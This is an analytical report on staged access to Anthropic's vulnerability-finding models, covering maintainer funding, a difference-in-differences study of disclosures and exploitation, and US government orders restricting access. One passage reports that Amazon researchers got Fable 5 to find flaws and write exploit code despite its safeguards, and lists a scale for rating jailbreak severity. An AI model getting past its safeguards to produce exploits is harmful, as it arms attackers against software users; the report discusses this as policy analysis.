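| OSS Scanner | Free scans without human review | Finding flaws; moves the checking to maintainers |
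| Patch the Planet | Experts using OpenAI's models | Checking and fixing |
| GitHub's fund | Cash and training | A project's general ability to handle security |
| Akrites | A shared team of engineers | Removing duplicates and fixing, including in abandoned projects |
| Gold Eagle | A government clearinghouse | Sorting and coordination |

Anthropic's larger contributions help most with finding flaws, which is already the fastest stage. OSS Scanner removes a bottleneck for Anthropic, whose outside firms can't check everything, but it leaves the checking to maintainers. A maintainer who knows the code may check a finding faster than an outside firm, so the arrangement can save effort overall if the project has enough staff, but otherwise it just adds to the maintainers' backlog.

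Akrites fits the problem best because it offers engineers and can combine duplicate reports before a maintainer sees them. How much it helps will depend on how many engineers its members actually contribute.

### Does $4 million match the work?

Dividing Anthropic's cash donation by the number of flaws it has reported gives a rough idea of scale:

$4 million ÷ 5,087 reports ≈ $790 per report

That pays for less than one day of a security professional's time at the $1,000 a day assumed earlier. Divided by project, the money comes to about $5,900 for each of the 680 projects, which have received seven or eight reports each. GitHub's fund gives a project $10,000 and doesn't send it any reports.

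Some fixes change a single line, while others take weeks. If each report needs an average of two days for checking, patching and release, the total is about $10 million:

5,087 reports × 2 days × $1,000 ≈ $10.2 million

On that assumption, the donation would cover about 40% of the work if all the money went to people who handle these reports. The actual share is lower because the recipients also run audits and training and serve projects that Anthropic has never scanned.

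The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which also pays outside firms to check reports and spare maintainers false alarms, at a cost it hasn't published. Many maintainers of the largest projects work for companies and don't need grants to review bug reports. Adding all of the March grants would raise the sum to $16.5 million at most, or about $3,200 per report, enough to cover the two days. But that money also has to help with reports from others, including other AI developers and companies like depthfirst.

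The shortfall would be worse if Anthropic also reported the 28,000 or so candidates still in the backlog, because its $4 million would then come to about $120 per report.

Reducing the work would be cheaper than paying for all of it. Anthropic could remove duplicates before sending reports, attach a tested patch and a working demonstration to each one, and hold back reports of minor flaws until a project has dealt with its serious ones. People would still have to do the rest, and volunteer-run projects would need money to pay them. Replacing a tenth of the Defender Advantage Fund with cash would provide another $3.5 million and nearly double Anthropic's donation, though the cash would cost the company more than the credits it replaced.

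## Has early access made software safer?

Anyone can look for patches in open-source projects, because their code is public. The effect of early access on the companies in Project Glasswing is much harder to check, because they mostly searched their own products, where, as KIberblick points out, they can fix flaws quietly. Most figures for these companies therefore come from Anthropic.

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its security team thought the model had a lower false-positive rate than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150,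 more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

The total has grown a lot since then. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher.

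These counts are weak evidence of how safe the software is, because safety depends on the flaws that remain. A search that finds 500 flaws in a program may miss 50 others or 50,000. The counts also include flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic said that Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws, but not how many of its 2,000 Cloudflare had fixed. And the counts rise with effort as well as with the quality of the model. Partners with free credits and a famous new tool had good reason to search harder than usual, and a public model might have found some of the same flaws. Separating the effects of effort and model quality requires comparing the partners with similar companies that didn't have Mythos Preview.

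### Comparing firms with and without access

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, made that comparison in November using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Suppose firms with access went from publishing 30 vulnerabilities a month to 90, while firms without access went from 10 to 15, a 50% increase. If the first group's number would also have risen by 50% without access, it would now be 45. In that case, access doubled the number, from 45 to 90.

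The groups can start at different sizes, but the method works only if both would have grown at the same rate without the new model, and nobody can directly observe whether they would have.

Mosk's data cover 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. Of these, 720 appear only in China's national database, and the rest come from the international public catalogue, whose entries are known as CVEs. The group with access consists of 13 firms: the 11 outside launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic bars Chinese firms from all its models, so none of them could join later and distort the comparison. The main estimate covers the six months before and after the launch.

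Many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, and the 13 firms' disclosures that month rose to nearly twice their 2025 average. Mosk therefore treats March as a month of partial access and measures month-by-month changes from February instead. The main estimate still counts March as part of the "before" period, which probably understates the effect a little.

Mosk also repeated the calculation for a fictitious launch in April 2025. An effect there would have meant that the method was picking up something other than Mythos, such as a seasonal pattern in when large American firms publish fixes. The estimated change was about −3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

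### More flaws published, and no slower fixes

After the real launch, the firms with access published about 120% more vulnerabilities than expected from their earlier numbers and the Chinese trend, or about 36 more per firm each month, compared with an earlier average of 29. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 13 firms, and the true increase could plausibly be between about 45% and 230%.

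Google's raw count averaged 671 a month from June to September, up from 70 before the launch. Microsoft's averaged 592, up from about 100, and the Linux Foundation's barely changed.

The extra flaws were not mostly trivial or easy ones. High-impact vulnerabilities rose the most, to about two and a half times the expected number. Memory-safety flaws roughly doubled, and so did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who is allowed to see a file.

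The firms probably weren't just publishing a backlog of old reports. The number of vulnerabilities that had waited more than three months for publication didn't rise, and the median wait fell from 75 days to 22. The shorter wait doesn't prove that the firms worked faster, because a firm may not request a catalogue number until a fix is ready.

The extra work also did not seem to slow down repairs. Mosk studied flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records the dates. Relative to other makers, the 13 firms took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and the data make a slowdown of more than about 13% unlikely. Linux distributors also passed on fixes as quickly as before, usually within a day.

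However, these tests include only flaws that somebody fixed and published. The estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, while Anthropic's partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Some of the difference comes from the roughly 40 other organisations in the programme, and some from flaws in companies' internal systems, which they may never publish. The rest could be flaws still waiting to be fixed, which Mosk's data don't include. Mosk accepts that the shortage of people to fix flaws may show up in that backlog.

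### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. Afterward, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-days, which attackers were already exploiting when the firms published them.

This looks like strong evidence that early access prevented attacks, but the share can fall without preventing any. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws, which stayed at about 6.5 a month for the 13 firms together. Before the launch they published about 340 vulnerabilities a month, and afterwards at least two thirds more:

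6.5 ÷ 340 ≈ 1.9% exploited within three months, before the launch

6.5 ÷ 570 ≈ 1.1% exploited within three months, after the launch

Attackers exploited as many flaws as before. The percentage fell because the firms published many more flaws that attackers weren't using.

Even the fall in the share is uncertain, and Mosk calls it suggestive. It is statistically significant over one month but not three when compared with the Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when compared with a second group of 26 large non-Chinese firms. Mosk compared the number of exploited flaws only with this second group, because attackers were known to have exploited just eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication. That comparison rules out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall.

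The unchanged number is still mildly good news, because every published flaw is a possible target and the firms published hundreds more of them. People also published about two thirds more ready-made exploit code for the firms' products, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Attackers don't seem to have used the extra opportunities, perhaps because their time was limited and they already had enough flaws to choose from.

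But the count ends too early to test the main argument for a head start, which is that early patches would prevent attacks once attackers had similar models. It covers flaws published by the end of May and follows each for up to three months, so it stops at about the time GLM-5.3 gave attackers a model close to Mythos Preview. Mosk adds that attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September before Glasswing began, so any fall in zero-days would appear later.

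### Where independent researchers went

Glasswing also affected outside researchers. Mosk followed 7,237 of them, each credited with at least one vulnerability published in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

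The change per person is small because most researchers are credited with very few flaws. For the 981 who had done more than half of their work on the 13 firms' code, the drop is about one flaw per person in that code every two years. Their reports on that code had already been declining gradually during 2025, so part of the drop might have happened anyway.

Mosk attributes this to the firms' own teams now finding the flaws first, which made searching their code less rewarding. Newcomers may have also made it less rewarding, since reports at the 13 firms from people with no credits in 2024 quadrupled. Many of these people presumably used public AI models.

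Either way, other software benefited, because experienced researchers moved to code that had received less attention. Supporters of staged access rarely mention this advantage. But a wide release would have given these researchers Mythos Preview, and they might have used it to find far more flaws in that code.

### How much of the effect was due to Mythos?

Mosk's estimates are in logarithms, so the main figure of 0.784 means that disclosures were e^0.784 ≈ 2.2 times what they would otherwise have been. The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison:

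| Comparison | Estimate | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 0.784 | +120% |
| The 27 best-identified Chinese firms only | – | about +90% |
| Chinese firms, allowing the 13 firms their own long-run trend | 0.687 | +99% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May only | 0.339 | +40% |
| Invented launch in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% |

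Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, two months before it announced Glasswing. The 13 firms could use Opus 4.6 but Chinese firms could not, so the main estimate partly measures access to a public model. When Mosk allows for this, the estimate for Mythos falls from 0.784 to 0.486. The separate estimate for the period since February is almost as large, at 0.452.

That division is rough. The February figure includes the effects of anything else that changed for the 13 firms around then, as well as some of the effect of their early use of Mythos in March. A different method, which gives more weight to the firms with the most vulnerabilities, still attributes nearly all of the effect to Mythos. Even so, this part of the study is the most relevant to wide release, because some of the benefit that the headline figure attributes to a restricted preview may have come from a model anyone outside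 the barred countries could buy.

The reports from outsiders support this reading. Individual researchers with no listed employer, few of whom can have had Mythos Preview, went from reporting about 11 flaws per firm each month to 33. Relative to Chinese products, that is a rise of about 75%. Better public models and general enthusiasm for AI bug-hunting explain why outsiders found more flaws in Google's code, which giving Google's staff a new model does not. The same two factors would also have helped Google's staff. But finds credited to the firms' own teams rose eightfold, from about four a month to 32, much faster than the outsiders' reports. This is the study's best evidence that early access itself made a difference.

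Another problem is that Anthropic chose as partners some of the largest and most skilled software companies in the world, which would probably have made good use of AI anyway. The result changes little when any one of the 13 is left out, so it doesn't depend on Google or Microsoft alone. But it doesn't show what a waterworks or a small software company would have done with the same access.

The Chinese firms are an imperfect match in other ways. Most are far smaller, and before the launch the average one published less than one vulnerability a month. Chinese law also requires software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what anyone may share abroad. That rule has been in force since 2021, so it affects the periods before and after the launch equally. If China had tightened the rule in April 2026, that would have undermined the result, but Mosk found no sign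 that it had, and Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch than before.

A temporary drop at VulDB could still have exaggerated the gap. VulDB, a private issuer of catalogue numbers that handles many flaws in Chinese products, issued 172 of these in April but only 18 in July, before recovering in August. However, total publication through all such outside issuers rose over the six months, which limits how much the drop could have affected the gap.

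The 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Adobe, Intel and SAP, resemble the partners more closely, but the effect measured against them is only 40% and weakly significant. This comparison has to stop in May because Anthropic gave access to about 150 unnamed organisations in June. The effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in those first two months than later. Some of the 26 may have had the model already. Mosk lists Cloudflare and Oracle as firms without access, but Anthropic, in one update, included Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs in the partners' results and cited Oracle's faster fixing. If firms in the comparison group were using Mythos Preview, the 40% estimate is too low.

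From May, the 13 firms could also have been using OpenAI's restricted models, so the later figures may not be due to Anthropic's Mythos alone. This matters for judging Mythos, but less for judging staged access, because OpenAI also staged access to its models.

The largest gap is that Mosk can track when a firm published a fix but not whether anyone installed it. If a hospital postpones its updates for a year, the 120% rise in disclosures does not make its machines safer and may even put them in more danger.

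Finally, no group in the study shows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Firms without early access would have found more flaws, and so would attackers. Mosk's results support giving defenders a strong model, but they don't show whether keeping it from others did more good than harm.

### The rise in recorded flaws

Epoch AI (2026) goes beyond the 13 firms, tracking 21 large software companies and open-source organisations. It chose them to avoid unreliable reports from lesser-known sources. These 21 published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June and about 2,500 in July. Before Mythos Preview was announced, their highest monthly total was about 490.

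This agrees with Mosk's finding but adds little about the cause. The 21 include Glasswing partners, such as Microsoft and Apple, and others that were not launch partners, such as Samsung and SAP, and there is no comparison group. In its first version of the count, Epoch AI also cautioned that part of the jump may reflect greater interest in looking for bugs.

The whole catalogue has grown just as strikingly. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), it gained about 106,000 entries in the first 11 months of 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025:

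| Month | Entries in 2025 | Entries in 2026 | High or critical in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 2,035 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | 2,561 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

AI isn't responsible for the whole rise in CVEs. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) explains that GitHub and VulnCheck had expanded their cataloguing and added old records. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that many open-source projects were getting sustained attention for the first time. But the June forecast of about 66,000 was far too low, and cataloguing changes alone probably couldn't have tripled the monthly figure between April and November. In *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing".

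The timing of the catalogue's growth makes it hard to credit the restricted previews. In April and May, when only selected organisations had Mythos Preview, the catalogue grew modestly. More than half of the year's entries came between August and November, after Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 had reached the public. Delays explain some of this, because a flaw found in April may not become public until July or later, but they don't explain why the numbers were still rising in November. VulnCheck can attribute only about 0.5% of the year's entries to Anthropic, although partners usually don't name the model that helped them find a flaw.

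If the aim is to find as many flaws as possible, these totals favour wide release. Thousands of people with good public models seem to have added far more flaws to the catalogue than a few hundred organisations with the best model. The totals don't show how many of those flaws had fixes that users installed, or what attackers were doing with the same public models.

### Recorded attacks have grown more slowly

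VulnCheck also counts the flaws that attackers are newly known to have exploited, regardless of the flaws' age. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found 884 in 2025, 15% more than the year before. The magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports nearly 500 in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 13% higher than in 2025, in a year when the number of recorded flaws more than doubled.

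In the first half, attackers exploited 23.4% of these flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 28.9% in 2025. This could be a success for defenders, but the figure for 2024 was 23.6%, so 2025 may just have been an unusually bad year. Meanwhile, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests that attackers were getting faster at using published flaws.

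VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identifies 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Fourteen is a small number, but the similar rate suggests that at least some of the flaws AI finds are useful to attackers. Garrity, who wrote the report, concluded that frontier models had so far been more likely to help defenders than attackers. He also asked on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) why so few of Glasswing's finds had become public. Mosk's data offer a partial answer, since many of the finds probably appeared as ordinary entries from Google or Microsoft.

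Attacks worldwide didn't surge while the strongest models were restricted, which is consistent with the theory behind staged access but equally consistent with other explanations. Attackers already had plenty of usable flaws before 2026, and a criminal group that can run only a few campaigns at once gains little from a thousand more flaws. Counts of actual attacks can't show whether a wide release in April would have caused a surge.

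The second half of the year will be a better test, because attackers have had GLM-5.3 since August. The early signs conflict. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck still found in November that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws. If that share holds for this year's 100,000 entries, attackers will have exploited about 1,400 of them, roughly twice as many as 1.4% of last year's entries.

That may be the wrong calculation, however. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 new catalogue entries and 674 flaws newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026, and warns against dividing one by the other. More organisations can now issue catalogue numbers, which raises the first count but not the second. The second count also uses the date a flaw was listed as exploited, which can be long after the attacks began, so some of this autumn's attacks won't appear in the figures until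 next year.

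## Who should decide who gets access: companies or governments?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided which banks, security firms and government agencies could use Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency (NSA) was among the organisations that had access but that Anthropic didn't name, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that two weeks after the launch, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to secure everything from banks to power plants, had no access. If the aim was to defend civilian infrastructure, CISA had a stronger claim to access than the NSA, but Anthropic didn't have to justify its choice to anyone.

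By the end of June, the US government was also deciding who got access. It had forced two Anthropic models offline, decided which American organisations could regain access to one of them, and asked OpenAI to limit a new model to a small group. It explained these decisions no better than Anthropic had explained its own.

### Objections to private control

A bank can usually ask for reasons and appeal when a public regulator turns it down, but one that Anthropic turned down in April had no comparable remedy. Anthropic has since published eligibility rules, and rejected applicants can apply again, but the rules don't provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company.

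There was a good reply to this objection in April. Nobody outside Anthropic knew the model well, and hearing every complaint would have taken time that defenders needed. A wrongly rejected company can also be let in a week later, but nobody can undo the harm if a wrongly approved one leaks access to criminals. The reply is weaker for a permanent programme with published rules, where a second opinion on a refusal would delay nobody else.

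A developer can also use access to reward companies it has ties to. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because competitive advantage in cybersecurity, which used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, now also depends on access to models. Amazon, one of the launch partners, is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. Selective access lets a developer earn money from a model it describes as too dangerous to sell to everyone.

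There is decent evidence that Anthropic didn't simply favour its allies. Its partners included Google, which builds competing models. Investing in Anthropic also didn't make Amazon keep quiet, as Amazon's own researchers found the weakness that led the government to shut down Anthropic's new models in June. But start-ups without access to the model still had to compete with CrowdStrike, which had it.

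The objection about power is more serious. A company that decides which countries can defend their networks is conducting a kind of foreign policy. It may have to choose between two governments that are hostile to each other, or decide whether an ally that has begun to jail its opposition should keep its access. Nobody elected the staff who would make these decisions, and anyone wanting to seize power in a country would have a reason to bribe them or infiltrate their ranks.

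*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by a former adviser to technology companies, says much of the public hostility to AI comes from a sense that companies are making decisions that should belong to people and their elected governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for slowing it down.

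However, a government that takes over these decisions holds more power than the company did. Euro-area banks without Mythos Preview could turn to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but a company that the US government refuses has no alternative authority to ask. Governments also attack other countries' computers. The NSA got Mythos Preview through Glasswing, a programme for defensive work, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* suggests that the agency's interest went beyond defence. Moving the decision to Washington therefore addresses the complaint that the decision-makers are unelected, but not the complaint that too few people hold too much power.

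### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump was unsure how much to intervene. Less than two weeks before he signed the order on AI and security, he postponed a ceremony for a similar order because he feared that order could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary system. It was to work as follows:

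1. Agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, and set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access.

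Press reports, including PBS's, described the 30-day period as coming before public release. The order puts it earlier, "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The government would therefore get a model before defenders did, and would help choose which defenders got access.

Delaying access for a government review could leave more flaws open when attackers catch up. In the earlier made-up example, defenders closed 400 flaws before attackers caught up after six months. If a review takes up the first month, they close only (5 − 2) × 100 = 300. The loss is smaller if officials test the model while the developer is still finishing it, which the order permits.

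The NSA is well qualified to judge a model, because it has excellent hackers and knows what foreign states can do. But giving it the decision is also awkward, because it breaks into foreign systems and so has some interest in flaws staying unfixed. Under this order, it would be among the first to see every model that is good at finding such flaws.

In one respect the order was more generous than the companies' programmes had been. It directed CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A government has more reason than a company to help such organisations, because they bring a developer little revenue or prestige.

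The order also ruled out using this system to create a mandatory licence for releasing AI models, but ten days later the government stopped a release by other means.

### The directive that took two models offline

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company switched off both models for everyone.

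The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

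On the published evidence, the government overreacted. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but Alex Stamos, who had read an analysis of the Amazon research, also found no risks beyond those that other public models already posed. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis.

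The US government may have had evidence that it didn't publish. US authorities were reportedly also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. That would be a much better reason for an emergency order than the Amazon report, at least for Mythos 5. Outsiders can't tell whether the group had gained access or how much that concern influenced the decision.

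The Commerce Department imposed the ban even though the government had relevant expertise. Government testers had spent weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and the department's CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. The order also hurt the government's own defenders, because parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, GovCon Wire reported, citing Nextgov/FCW.

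Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical concerns about the use of AI in war, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic was suing. The dispute may have had nothing to do with the directive, but the government can't easily dispel the suspicion that it did without giving its reasons.

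Anthropic didn't argue that governments should stay out of such decisions. It said they should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In late June it also proposed a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, with four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
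- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily could someone else discover it or look it up?

The Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, officials could have reached that conclusion in days and left the model running. But the scale comes from Anthropic and several of its partners, all of which sell AI services or depend on them, so a government would need to check the scores itself.

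### Approved customers only

The government relented in stages, and on Friday 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions, all American, were to get it. Project Glasswing had included about 200 organisations from many countries. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter granting permission changed nothing for Fable 5, so for a few days nobody could use that filtered model, even though some users had access to the more dangerous Mythos 5.

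OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day but limited access to a small group. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said the government had requested the limit. Sol was better at hacking than OpenAI's earlier models but below the company's Critical threshold. In OpenAI's tests, it found flaws in Chromium and Firefox but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

Accounts differ on who picked the users. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which sounds as if it was only informing officials. O'Brien reported that only customers approved by the administration, roughly 20 of them, could use the model. Quartz (2026) described the result as a government-curated access list that went beyond the voluntary reviews in the June order. O'Brien's and Quartz's accounts are more likely to be right, since OpenAI itself objected to the arrangement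 as a "government access process".

OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the fastest route to a general release, but said it should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company also objected for commercial reasons, since every week of delay cost it sales, but its argument about defenders is still sound. Twenty customers is fewer than half the number Anthropic admitted on the first day of Glasswing, and Sol was less of a threat to the public than a model that can build whole attacks unaided.

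Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected to how the administration was choosing company by company who could use the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Critics had made much the same complaint about Anthropic in April, but government officials can be held to a higher standard than companies because officials wield state power.

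The controls on both Anthropic models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after 19 days offline. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a share of its computing power.

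The voluntary review system from the June order did not become much more open. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access. Some of the tests must stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass them and adversaries could learn what the government considers dangerous. This doesn't justify hiding the rules on how long a review may take or how the government helps choose the first users.

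### Promises without a law

Companies and the US government now share some of these decisions. Anthropic applies its own rules to the lower tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, and the government takes part in the review only for the highest. The joint review covers the users who could do the most damage, where a government has the most to contribute. Anthropic and the government haven't published what happens if they disagree.

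On 29 September, Trump and the heads or representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they stay within limits, an internal team and then an outside auditor check that monitoring, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

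The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026 they are to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

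These measures could make staged access safer, for example if an auditor finds that a developer isn't watching its approved users closely enough. But they don't determine who gets approved, so a company could meet every deadline and still give its best model only to its largest customers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to go further and outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on using AI to speed up its own development, and control of the overall pace. The government could block training or releases, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. These principles, too, mostly concern what developers may build and release. But a legal power to block releases would replace improvised orders like the one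 in June, if Congress attached the transparent process that Anthropic asked for.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out small ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big developers can absorb the fixed costs, while the rules would not work at all for the many small, specialised models that businesses use.

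Sacks is right about the costs if the rules apply to everyone. An audit that Anthropic could easily afford could ruin a ten-person company. Congress could avoid most of this by regulating only models that tests show to have dangerous abilities, as the June order does. Model size alone would be a poor test for hacking ability, since the small GLM-5.3-Flash built a working Chrome exploit for about $20. The rules may still be expensive for a company that publishes such a model, but that expense would serve a purpose.

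Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even the best of Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". He and Sacks agree on little, but both have reason to resist making Anthropic's practices the standard for everyone.

### Access across borders

Other countries had no say in who got access. Britain had the best access among them in April because it already had a government body that tested AI models, the AI Security Institute (AISI). The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through AISI. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until at least June, and euro-area banks still had no access when the directive came.

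The directive did less practical damage abroad than it first appears, because it applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foreign members of Glasswing lost the upgrade to Mythos 5, but they could in principle keep using Mythos Preview, which was nearly as good. When Mythos 5 came back, American organisations got it first, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its partners abroad.

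The episode did more damage to trust. Anthropic turns down some applicants because their governments could force them to hand over access. In June the US government compelled Anthropic to withdraw access in a single evening, without giving detailed reasons. A foreign water company that builds its defences around an American model now has to plan for losing access to it, perhaps during an attack.

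The United States also influences access in ordinary times. A European firm that wants to use Anthropic's highest tier to test a European power grid must pass a review that involves the US government. The US has a legitimate interest, because the same skills could be used to attack an American grid. But the firm's own government, which is responsible for the European grid, has no formal part in the review. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad.

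How unequal this leaves countries depends on the software. Fixes to American products also protect foreign users, but no American partner has a reason to look for flaws in another country's tax system or railway signalling. Published flaws have increased more at firms with early access than at the Chinese firms Anthropic excludes, which suggests that software can fall behind quickly when its makers lack access.

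Allies could reduce their dependence by setting up national institutes that test models before release, as Britain has. Such an institute can build up its own experts, and a developer can give one vetted public body access far more easily than it can judge hundreds of foreign companies. The institute could then scan the country's most important systems itself. It would still need the US government not to restrict its access, which would have to be settled by treaty rather than by a company's terms of service.

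Without such assurances, more countries will turn to open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. The best of these are Chinese. Stamos said in June that, if the administration wanted to beat China, shutting down Fable was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do".

### Four ways to decide

Companies could decide who gets access, either at their own discretion or under published criteria with an outside appeal. A government or an independent body covering the whole industry could also decide.

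| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company at its own discretion | Fastest: about 50 organisations on Glasswing's first day | Knows the model best, but often knows little about the applicant | Weak | Favours customers, investors or its home country |
| Company under published criteria, with outside appeal | Days or weeks, longer for an appeal | The same, plus a second opinion | Moderate | Writes criteria that suit its best customers |
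| Government approval | Up to 30 days under the June order; unpredictable outside it | Knows the threats and has secret intelligence | Strong if a law sets limits, otherwise weak | Punishes critics, rewards friends or keeps flaws for spying |
| Independent industry body | Slow to set up, then possibly quick | Can hire from both sides | Strong if its decisions bind the companies | Large members shut out smaller rivals |

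In the first weeks after a developer discovers a dangerous capability, it is hard to improve on letting the company decide who gets access, because speed matters most and there are few enough users for staff to know each one. This works less well as the programme grows, because staff no longer know the applicants and have more opportunities to favour some of them.

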